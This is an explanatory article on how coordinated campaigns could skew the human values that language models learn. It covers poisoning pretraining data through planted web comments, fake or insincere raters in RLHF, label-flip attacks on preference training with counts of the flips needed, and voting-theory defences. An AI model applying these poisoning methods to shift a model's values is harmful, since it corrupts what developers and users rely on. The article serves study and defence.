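# Can coordinated persuasion campaigns capture the human values that AI systems learn?

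## How AI systems learn values from people, and how a campaign could interfere

Value learning means using human text, choices or ratings to infer how an AI system should behave. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on it because nobody has managed to write down everything that makes an answer good, especially on moral questions. Instead, they collect evidence from people, such as web pages, records of which answer someone preferred, and survey responses. A value dataset is a collection of such evidence that a developer uses to teach or test a model's values.

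A value dataset is useful only to the extent that it reflects what people really think, and organised groups have always had reasons to misrepresent public opinion. A coordinated campaign is an organised effort to make a view seem more widely or more independently held than it is. It may also try to persuade people, so that the view becomes as common as it appears. Whether such a campaign could change an AI model's values depends first on how the model acquires values from people.

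### Where human values enter

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, which comes first and is by far the larger, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant that behaves in particular ways. Across these stages, the model learns values from four kinds of material that people produce.

The pretraining corpus is the biggest of them. OpenAI says it trained its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including general web content, reference works and source code. Nobody labels the moral claims in such text as right or wrong, but a model learns which judgments people commonly make, and what reasons they give, by predicting how people finish sentences about slavery, debt or caged hens. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants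 its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because so much human text went into its training.

Outsiders know most about the open corpora, which come very largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by an automated crawler. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open Olmo models, and 100% of those in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3. Before training, software reduces each page to plain text, and filters then remove duplicates, repetitive pages, pages in the wrong language and pages that a quality classifier scores too low. The filters mostly judge whole documents, so a reader's comment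 that gets through text extraction is kept or removed along with the article above it. Anthropic runs its own crawler, which follows site owners' instructions about crawling and avoids pages that require a login, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Figures from Common Crawl therefore apply to Claude only by analogy.

Paid raters supply a second kind of training data, called preference data. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people would rate highly, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

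Choices have to become scores somewhere along the way, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it in a general form that covers whole sequences of actions. For two single answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), it comes down to this:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

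Suppose the question is whether the suffering of farm animals should count in farm policy. Answer A includes it as a factor, while Answer B covers only prices and food supply. A hundred raters compare the two, and 60 choose A. With the best-fitting scores, the formula gives 0.6, so r(A) − r(B) = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If 90 raters had chosen A, the gap would be ln(90/10), or about 2.20. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding five points to both scores would not change them.

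In practice, a reward model is a neural network that has to score answers no rater ever saw, so it is fitted to many thousands of comparisons at once, and the votes on one pair do not alone determine that pair's scores. Also, if 60% of raters prefer answer A and the developer optimises hard, an assistant trained to maximise its score will give A nearly always, rather than 60% of the time. A narrow majority among raters can therefore produce nearly uniform behaviour in the model, so which answer scores higher can matter more than the size of the gap.

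Ordinary users are a third source. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, correct the assistant, or just talk to it. OpenAI lists information that users provide or generate among the training data for GPT-5.6, which could include all of these. A developer hires its raters and can check their work, but users sign up on their own, and one person may hold several accounts.

The remaining route is through written principles. A developer can ask members of the public what an assistant should do, turn their replies into rules, and train on the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a paper by Anthropic researchers and others, describes carrying out the whole process, from choosing a target population and gathering principles from it to training and evaluating a model on the result. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its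 own rules, and changed some rules where the two disagreed. In a related exercise, OpenAI had participants rank answers and then rate six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Such a group is tiny compared with the number of people who wrote the text in a web corpus, and a single sentence in a rulebook can affect many answers.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI mix these sources in 2026

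Neither company relies on one source. Anthropic's method goes back to Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, so that human feedback is no longer the only guide (Fortune, 2026). The company published a new constitution in January 2026, after taking comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and uses it at several stages of training. Claude also uses the constitution to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses that paid raters would otherwise have to make. In the September system card, Anthropic still reports using crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards, found no meaningful change in the training section of the November card for the newer Fable 5.2, though he gave it only one line (Mowshowitz,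 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec. OpenAI treats it as a common framework for training, evaluation and governance, and revises it in response to public feedback. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports alignment improvements in both the composition of the pretraining data and the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

This mixture blocks some kinds of manipulation but not others. An AI ranker that works from a constitution doesn't count votes, so a campaign can't influence its rankings by recruiting voters. But the ranker is a language model that learned what words like "cruel" and "fair" mean from the same web text as every other model. Slanted text in the corpus could therefore affect both the assistant and the model that ranks its responses. And if a few dozen well-placed survey responses would change a principle, a campaign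 wouldn't need to fake a thousand raters. How much any of this matters depends on the proportions of the mixture. The training section of Anthropic's card lists the components but not their proportions.

### Capture, and three ways to attempt it

A campaign captures a model's learned values when it causes a lasting shift in them toward its own position, and the population that the model should learn from does not endorse that shift. A chatbot that looks up a propaganda page and repeats it once has not been captured, because its values have not changed lastingly. A model that leans toward a campaign's view because most people already held it has not been captured either, because the campaign did not cause the leaning. The shift is also not capture if the population endorses the new position after thinking it over, because the model has then learned the values it should.

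Take the farm question again, and imagine a trade association of egg producers that wants assistants to treat the suffering of hens as irrelevant. (A charity that wanted the opposite could use all the same means, and the definition of capture does not depend on who is right about hens.)

The association could use fabricated participants, meaning accounts, respondents or authors that pose as independent people. If it gets 25 accounts into the pool of raters and all 25 choose answer B, the tally moves from 60–40 to 60–65. The gap in scores becomes ln(60/65), about −0.08, so the reward model now scores B higher, although no real person has changed their mind. Similarly, invented farmers could comment under news articles that end up in the corpus, and invented citizens could respond to a public consultation. Identity checks are the natural defence, since the deception is about who is speaking.

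Insincere reports get past those checks because they come from real people, who state something other than what they privately think. For example, 12 of the 60 raters who favour A might work in a farming town and pick B because they fear their choices will become known. The tally would then be 48–52 and the gap ln(48/52), again about −0.08. These 12 switches have exactly the same effect as 25 fakes, because each one takes a vote from A and gives it to B. Raters may also misreport to pull the finished model toward their own preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this behaviour, and they call a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by it. Whether any good rule for pooling judgments has that property is a theoretical question.

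Finally, the association could change what people believe. It pays for advertising, school visits and a documentary series, and two years later 12 of the raters who once favoured A sincerely favour B. The tally is 48–52. The resulting dataset may match, row for row, the one that the frightened raters left. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, explain that a preference ordering records what somebody chose but not why. In their example, a person puts career before relationships, and the choice looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Statistical analysis of the ratings alone therefore could not distinguish the persuaded raters from the frightened ones. That would require more information about the raters, such as what they say in private or what they thought two years earlier.

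Persuasion is also the hardest case for the definition of capture. Edelman and colleagues want models of value that can distinguish a change of mind that a person would endorse on reflection from a drift caused by pressure or manipulation. If the documentaries were honest and the viewers would keep their new opinion after hearing the other side, it is hard to say that the egg producers have captured anything. If the films hid relevant facts, capture seems more plausible, even though the viewers are just as sincere. Whether a persuaded population's values are still its own needs a separate argument. The definition is easier to apply if the campaign reached only the raters and did not change the wider public's views, because the model will then learn a view that its intended population does not hold, however sincere the raters are.

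### The four links

For capture to happen, four things must all hold. The campaign has to produce a signal, whether in text, ratings or survey answers. The signal has to enter the data that a developer uses. The model has to learn it. And the effect has to survive whatever training comes later. As a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(capture) = P(signal) × P(entry, given the signal) × P(learning, given entry) × P(survival, given learning)

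If each link had a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 6% of the time. That is only somewhat reassuring, because a campaign can try many times and in many places.

Planted text can pass some steps on the way into training data far more easily than others. Graf and colleagues studied data poisoning, which means placing or altering training data to change what a model learns, using reader comments on web pages as their test case. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In simulations, about 72% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for Dolma 3. Together, these rates give any one page about a 0.13% chance of carrying a planted comment into the training data. That chance is small, but 0.13% of Common Crawl is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The estimate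 may be too high, since the team posted nothing on live sites and some sites will have defences that do not show in a stored page.

In one experiment, small models picked up a planted preference during pretraining but mostly lost it in post-training. Researchers trained the models on text in which about one token in 100,000 came from passages favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, the model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained only on clean text. After ordinary post-training on clean conversations, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%, a difference that may be no more than noise. Seeing this decline required testing at both stages, since a test of the finished assistant alone might have found no effect. The result may not carry over to moral values. A view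 about animal suffering, for example, bears on many more questions than a preference for one aircraft maker, and might fade faster or not at all.

Other kinds of evidence cover other parts of the chain. Persuasion experiments and field studies of propaganda concern the signal, that is, whether people change what they believe or what they are willing to say. Documented cases of fake respondents and searches of web archives concern the signal's entry into the dataset. In training experiments, researchers put the material into the dataset themselves, so they assume the signal and its entry and measure what the model does with it. Audits of deployed chatbots cover the end of the chain, where causes are hardest to trace. A slanted answer about hens could come from a campaign's text in the corpus, from the honest opinions of many farmers, or from a web page the chatbot had just opened, which would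 not have changed the model itself.

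## What theory says about pooling judgments when some are dishonest

A rater who compares only two answers has no reason to lie, because voting for the answer they think is worse can only help that answer. With three or more answers, lying can get the rater a result they prefer. Economists who study voting have long known this, and their results apply to RLHF because fitting one reward model to many people's choices amounts to holding an election.

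### Reward training as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count, in this setting, is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly chosen rival. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training adjusts each answer's score r(y) until no further change improves the fit. At that point the win rate that the model predicts for each answer, averaged over its rivals z, equals the actual one:

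average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry formula for a gap of t between two scores. The left side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher score must also have the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and a score for each answer that can be adjusted independently. A real reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model ranks one answer above another even though every rater preferred the other. Borda count is therefore an idealisation of what reward models do.

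Borda counts are easy to manipulate. Suppose the farm question has a third answer, C, which only tells the user to ask a vet. 55 raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, A, C. Answer A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for a Borda count of 77.5%. B's count is 72.5%. If 11 of B's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to A, A beats C only 89% of the time, its count drops to 72%, and B comes first, even though nobody has changed their vote between A and B. If the raters see two nearly identical versions of C, six dishonest raters are enough to put B first. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates a particular problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

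This trick would have failed under another way of counting. Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the election then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests even if all 45 of B's supporters lie about C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists rules that favour head-to-head winners among the possible defences and describes them as harder to manipulate than Borda.

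Voters can still game Copeland's rule in other situations, as they can every reasonable alternative. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s. The theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, provided that people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Either such a rule always follows one particular voter, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying. The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise. To exploit one, a voter also needs a fair idea of how everyone else will vote, which a lone rater rarely has but a well-funded campaign might.

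### The price of making honesty pay

Kleine Buening and colleagues worked out what the theorem means for RLHF. In their setting, k raters each label a fixed list of n comparisons between answers. Rater i values an answer by a weighted sum of its d features, using private weights θᵢ. The developer wants the model with the highest average value across raters. Each rater cares only about how the finished model behaves, and may label the comparisons as if their weights were different.

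One of their examples has two raters and two features, information about prices and concern for hens. Rater 1 cares only about prices, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 only about hens, with weights (0, 1). A balanced answer has features (½, ½), and a commercial one has (¾, 0). If both raters are honest, the balanced answer is worth 1 in total and the commercial one ¾, so the developer picks the balanced answer. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike concern for hens and reports (1, −1), the balanced answer seems to be worth only ½ in total, and the developer picks the commercial one. Rater 1's real benefit rises from ½ to ¾, while rater 2's falls from ½ to 0.

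A single liar can do far more harm than that. Suppose k − 1 raters each put weight B/(k − 1) on the same feature, for a combined weight of B. The remaining rater claims a weight of B, the largest allowed, on a feature that nobody cares about, such as an answer's length. Answers with that feature also contain a little of something this rater does like. Everyone else loses almost everything, even though the liar gains very little. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for an existing method that estimates each rater's weights and then maximises a cautious estimate of total value.

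A strategyproof training method removes the incentive to lie, but in the worst case it gives raters much less value than they could have had. For any such method, some group of k raters gets an average value that falls short of the best possible by at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where a favourite answer is worth 1. In that case the method achieves at most 1/k of the best average, which is a tenth with ten raters.

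The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each rater values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost zero. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so by Gibbard–Satterthwaite it must either follow one rater or always choose between the same two answers. If it follows one of k raters, that rater's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, with an average value of about 1/k, while their second choice is everyone else's favourite and averages nearly 1. If it always chooses between the same two answers, nobody may want either of them. Choosing which rater to follow at random doesn't help. When the raters all have different favourites but share a second choice, the method still picks one rater's favourite instead of the answer they all value at nearly 1.

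Real raters seldom disagree so completely, and a newer result is more favorable to ordinary RLHF. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained on pooled ratings benefits or harms each rater, on average, as if it drew a rater at random for every question and followed that rater's choice. In such a lottery nobody gains by voting against their own preference, so the 11 raters who lied about answer C would only have hurt themselves. The result holds if raters always pick the answer they prefer. Raters whose honest choices would favor their preferred answer only, for example, 60% of the time can still gain by choosing it every time.

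The two results differ because the model in this analysis answers roughly in proportion to the votes. If the developer optimises so hard that the top-scoring answer appears nearly every time, the lottery becomes an election with a single winner, and people can again gain by lying about C. A lottery can also serve people badly, especially when a few care intensely and the majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such pattern and only limited welfare losses in four datasets of human choices, on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

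### Exaggeration and added voices

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own worst case by also assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Their algorithm, the "pessimistic median", uses each rater's choices to estimate that rater's weights, with a margin of error. For each feature it takes the median weight across raters instead of the mean. It then selects the model that does best if the true weights are the least favourable ones within those margins.

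In the simplest case, ten raters each report one weight, the amount by which A's score should exceed B's. Nine report +0.2 and one reports −10. The mean is (9 × 0.2 − 10)/10 = −0.82, so one rater makes B the winner. The median stays at +0.2.

In RLHF, raters choose between options instead of entering a weight such as −10. A rater with a weight of +0.2 picks A about 55% of the time, and one with a weight of −10 practically never does, so a rater can exaggerate a preference for B by choosing it every time. Pooling all ten raters' choices limits the damage, but B still narrowly wins here because A gets only 49.5% of the votes.

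Under the median, the tenth rater could report −0.1 or −10 and the result would be the same. Since the features are independent, the developer turns each one fully up or fully down according to the sign of its median weight, and exaggeration cannot change that sign. Honesty would be exactly optimal if the developer knew the reported weights perfectly. With limited data, estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, of order √(d/n). The shortfall in average value is at most of order

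√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Both bounds leave out logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours. Quadrupling the number of raters halves √(d/k) but quadruples k√(d/n) if each rater labels the same number of comparisons. To keep k√(d/n) from growing, each rater would have to label 16 times as many.

The quality guarantee assumes that the median of many raters' weights is close to their mean, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically. But if 60% of raters have a weight of +0.1 and 40% sincerely have a weight of −1, the mean is −0.34, while the median remains +0.1 no matter how many raters the developer hires. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, though the few who need the grant need it badly. The tenth rater in the example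 might be one of those few, and a median would discount their strong feeling just as it discounts exaggeration.

A median limits how far any one response can pull the result, but it doesn't protect against added responses. Suppose 65 people approve of a principle and 35 disapprove, and count each approval as +1 and each disapproval as −1. The mean is +0.30 and the median is +1. If a campaign adds 31 fake disapprovals, the count becomes 65 to 66, the mean falls to just below zero, and the median falls to −1, even though no fake response is more extreme than a real one.

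A cleverer voting rule will not solve this either. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) study rules that meet two modest requirements: casting a second copy of a vote never gets the voter a better result, and voting never gets anyone a worse result than not voting. A second copy therefore leaves the voter neither better nor worse off, so if voters are never indifferent between outcomes, it cannot change the outcome. Such a rule can respond to which opinions are present but not to how many people hold them, so a 65–35 split gives the same result as a 1–99 split.

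Bonifacio and Fioravanti also describe a 2008 theorem by Vincent Conitzer about voting rules that use chance, treat all voters and options alike, and withstand fake voters who vote in different ways. Any such rule sometimes picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random, picks the one that all voters prefer, and tosses a coin if they disagree.

It helps to favor the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes supermajority rules under which fakes cannot force a change but genuine voters still can, provided that fakes make up no more than about a third of the electorate. If fakes are a share s of the voters, a change must win more than s + (1 − s)/2 of the vote, so it can pass only if most genuine voters support it. When every genuine voter wants the change and every fake opposes it, the change gets 1 − s of the vote, which exceeds the threshold only if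 s is below 1/3. In the example, a change would need 82 of the 131 votes, so the 66 disapprovals could not overturn an existing principle, but the 65 real approvers could not introduce a new one either.

The rule requires a good estimate of s, and on a new moral question a developer may have no status quo to default to. Low turnout among honest people makes the problem worse by raising the fakes' share. *Safe Voting* (2020) extends the analysis to abstention, which matters here because nearly everyone abstains from a consultation about an AI rulebook.

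### How many labels an attacker must change

Other researchers assume some corruption and calculate how much an attacker would need. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses a simplified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the assistant on preference data without a separate reward model. In the simplified form, the assistant's answers depend on a weighted sum of fixed features.

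Each comparison in the training data pushes the model's weights in some direction, and training settles where the pushes cancel. Flipping one label changes the total push by a fixed amount, at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. Let g be the total push from the honest data on a model already at the attacker's target. The flipped labels have to cancel g, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) of them, where ‖g‖ is the size of g. If ‖g‖ = 20 and 2β = 1, the minimum is 20 flips. Because g is a sum over the whole dataset, twice as much data of the same kind requires roughly twice as many flips.

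Twenty flips would suffice only if they all pushed at full strength in exactly the right direction. Yang and colleagues use this to certify that some attacks are impossible. No set of K flips can reach the target exactly if

‖g‖² > B²[K + μK(K − 1)]

where B is the largest push from any one flip and μ, between 0 and 1, is the similarity in direction between the two most similar flips. With ‖g‖ = 20 and B = 1, a μ of 0.1 rules out every attack of up to 58 flips. With μ = 1, the certificate stops at 19. A large dataset will usually contain some pair of nearly identical comparisons, which puts μ close to 1, so this certificate may add little to the simple minimum. It also covers one target at a time, whereas a campaign might be content with any of a thousand models that take its side.

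*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) is less reassuring. It derives upper and lower bounds on the fewest label flips needed to steer a reward model that is linear in fixed features. Labels affect such a model only through those features. When there are far fewer features than comparisons, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model, and the attacker can choose the set that requires the fewest flips. Someone who wants to change a model's answers about hens may therefore not need to flip the most obvious labels about hens, and a developer who checks only those could miss the attack. The bounds are idealised because they assume the attacker can set the share of votes on each comparison to any fraction.

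A defender can also prepare for the worst case without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes discarding the K comparisons whose flips could change the model most. Its guarantee holds for any set of up to K flips. The developer loses some honest information even if nobody attacks, and the bound on that loss grows in proportion to K/N, where N is the number of comparisons. The loss is small when guarding against 1% false labels, but the bound is 24 times as large when guarding against 24%, the share of fakes in the 65–35 example. All these figures come from linear models, and only experiments with corrupted ratings can show how closely large neural networks follow them.

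### What coordination changes

The guarantees against lying cover one rater at a time, with everyone else's reports held fixed. A group can achieve what none of its members could alone, even under the median and without any fakes. Suppose the three raters are an egg producer, a sugar producer and a member of the public. The model can either play down (+1) or stress (−1) the suffering of hens, and likewise the harms of sugar.

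| Rater | Weight on playing down hens' suffering | Weight on playing down sugar's harms | Value if all are honest | Value after a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg producer | +3 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Sugar producer | −2 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Member of the public | −3 | −3 | +6 | −6 |

If all three are honest, both medians are −2 and the model stresses both harms. If the two producers instead agree to back each other's cause, both medians turn positive and the model plays down both harms. Each producer then gains 2, while the member of the public loses 12. Neither producer could have done this alone. If only the egg producer lied, the model would play down sugar's harms but still stress the hens' suffering, and the egg producer would end up at −5.

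The pessimistic median also depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person. It estimates weights separately for each rater, so without identity checks, a person with five accounts counts as five raters. Pooled RLHF has a similar weakness. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the makeup of the rating pool already determines how much weight each person's views get.

These theorems do not cover persuasion, because they take each rater's private preferences as given. If a campaign changes a rater's mind, the rater will report the new opinion honestly, and a strategyproof method will count it like any other.

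## How a false consensus can form among real people

The results on honest voting assume that each rater knows their own mind and decides alone what to report. In practice, people usually hear others' opinions before giving their own. They may go along with the others because they think the others know more, or because disagreeing would harm them in some way. Economists have a model for each motive. In both models, real people can publicly agree on an answer that most of them would not have given on their own, and a campaign may need to influence only one or two of them to cause this.

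### Copying whoever spoke first

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In the model, people choose one at a time between two options, one of which is better for everybody. Each person has some private evidence about which option is better and can see what earlier people chose, but not what evidence they had.

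Suppose the members of a farming forum vote in turn on whether a new type of cage injures hens. It does, but the members don't know this and initially consider both answers equally likely. Each member has looked at a few cages, and this private evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. A member who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first member has only their own evidence and votes according to it, so the second can work out what that evidence was. If the second member's evidence agrees, they vote the same way. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and the second member tosses a coin.

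Now suppose both have voted "no", and the third member's own evidence says "yes". If the cage is harmful, two "no" votes come up with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. The third member's evidence would say "yes" 70% of the time if the cage is harmful and 30% of the time if it is harmless. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

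P(harmless) = (0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57

The third member's best guess is therefore "no", despite their own evidence. Since they would vote "no" whatever they had seen, the fourth member learns nothing from their vote. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third member starts afresh. The first two votes are both "yes" 59.5% of the time, both "no" 19.5% of the time, and split 21% of the time. The chance that the forum eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. The general formula, for private evidence that is right with probability p, gives the same figure:

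P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)] = 0.39/1.58 ≈ 0.247

Members who vote late are therefore right about 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% they would have achieved alone. If 101 members had voted in secret, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.01% of the time. The members had plenty of evidence between them, but none of it became public after the first few votes.

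### Two fabricated votes

If a campaign casts the first two votes, both "no", and the other members believe they are genuine, the chance of a wrong consensus rises from 24.7% to 100%. One fabricated vote at the start raises it to about 74%, because the second member goes along 65% of the time and otherwise the forum starts over. A single fake expert has the same effect as two ordinary fake members, because in the model the second member always follows a first member whom everyone believes to be even slightly better informed. In a secret ballot of 1,000 people, by contrast, two extra votes would change the tally by about 0.2%.

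A campaign has a harder time when members suspect that some votes are fake. Suppose members know that one voter in three is a fake who always votes "no". After two "no" votes, a member whose own evidence favors "yes" now puts the chance that the cage is harmless at 49%, and so votes "yes". It now takes three "no" votes in a row to start the cascade. A "yes" vote keeps its full weight, since only real members cast those. In *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, Poojary and Berry (2020) found that in some scenarios a larger share of fakes reduces the chance of the outcome they are pushing. Suspicion also hurts real members who think the cage is harmless, because everyone discounts their votes too.

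Cascades also break easily. A cascade rests on the evidence of about two people, however many have joined it, and everyone in the model knows this. Suppose an inspector publishes a report that the cage is harmful, and such reports are right only 65% of the time, less often than any one member's evidence. A member with "yes" evidence who has seen two "no" votes and the report puts the chance that the cage is harmless at 41%. That member goes back to voting on their own evidence, so votes become informative again. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated how much occasional public reports help when they and private evidence are each right 75% of the time. Without any reports, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one report per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

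They also describe what may be a real case. Among 84 growers in a New Mexico village, the share planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided the new corn tasted worse.

The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021; final version in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, 2024) describes other ways for a cascade to end. Someone better informed may arrive late, or people may merely suspect that the facts have changed. A cascade may never start if people can answer on a fine scale, since small differences in their evidence then show up in their answers. If people can see each other's evidence, the group eventually settles on the right choice.

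The model therefore describes some value datasets much better than others. It fits likes, up-or-down votes and consultations that display a running tally. It fits essays less well, because writers give reasons that readers can check. Paid raters who never see one another's choices cannot start a cascade while they work, although they may arrive with opinions they picked up in an earlier one.

### Hiding an opinion

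Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting what one wants under social or political pressure. Kuran developed the idea to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that the revolution came as a surprise because many people who wanted change hid their views while the opposition looked weak, which kept it looking weak.

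In Kuran's model, a person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference is the one they express openly. What they say depends on reputation and integrity. Taking a side brings more rewards when more people are on it, but people dislike saying what they don't believe. They don't consider the effect on policy, because a single voice hardly changes it.

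Suppose, for example, that taking a side in public is worth 10 points times the share of people who openly take that side, and that being honest adds 6 points. A resident of a farming town privately thinks that the suffering of hens should count in farm policy, and expects a share S of the town to say so openly. Speaking honestly is worth 10S + 6, and going along with the other side is worth 10(1 − S), so the resident will speak up only if S is above 20%. Someone for whom honesty is worth just 2 points will speak up only if S is above 40%, and someone for whom it is worth more than 10 will speak up even if nobody else does.

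Everyone thus has a threshold, and the exact thresholds can matter more than the opinions behind them. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) demonstrated this with an imaginary crowd of 100 potential rioters. For a smaller example, suppose ten residents attend a public meeting, and all of them privately believe that the suffering of hens should count. They differ only in how many others they must hear say so before they will say it themselves.

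| Meeting | Others each resident must hear first | Residents who end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One resident becomes more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| The cautious group plus one fabricated speaker | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

In the original group, the first speaker prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the resident who needed to hear one person now needs to hear two, nobody follows the first speaker. The minutes of the meeting would show unanimous concern for hens in the first case and only one concerned resident in the second, even though each resident's private opinion is the same in both cases. An egg producers' association that wanted to keep the group quiet would need to frighten only one person.

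The cautious group has two stable states. In the first, one person speaks and nobody else joins. In the second, all ten speak, and each hears nine others and has no reason to stop. Adding one impostor who speaks is enough to move the group from the first state to the second, and the ten would keep speaking after the impostor left. In this case, the impostor would make the public record more accurate. In one of Kuran's own examples, open support for change falls back to zero if people expect it to be below 50%, and climbs to 80% if they expect it to be higher.

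Such knife-edge results depend on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups whose members sometimes speak too early or stay silent too long, in one version about 3% of the time on average. This removed most of the unpredictability, because someone who speaks early by chance can restart a stalled sequence. The effect grows with the size of the group, so frightening one person would rarely silence a large online population. Macy and Evtushenko still agree with Granovetter that a group can get stuck at a level of participation that doesn't match its members' preferences. To find out whether a real town is stuck, researchers need to measure the opinions people conceal.

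### When imitation and fear combine

When people hide their opinions, they can also change what others believe. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim, the repetition makes it easier to recall and so more plausible, and more people repeat it. Some of them have learned it from others, and some only want to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein call activists "availability entrepreneurs" when they try to start a cascade, typically by fixing attention on particular cases.

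The egg producers might publicise one farm that went bankrupt after a ban on cages. Some residents conclude that bans ruin farmers. Others doubt it but keep quiet, so a newcomer to the town hears about the bankruptcy many times and never hears the doubts. The newcomer comes to believe sincerely that bans ruin farmers, partly because other residents hid what they thought. An early secret ballot would have revealed the doubts, but one held ten years later, in a town full of newcomers, might reveal few.

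These cascades can be confined to one region, one demographic group or a core of activists. A developer that recruits its raters from a single place or platform could therefore pick up a consensus the wider population does not share.

A view that spread through an availability cascade may still be true. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include McCarthyism, but also the struggle for black civil rights and the rise of feminism. They point out that availability campaigns often start debates on long-neglected problems, so evidence of a cascade isn't enough to show capture.

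### How much a thousand raters are worth

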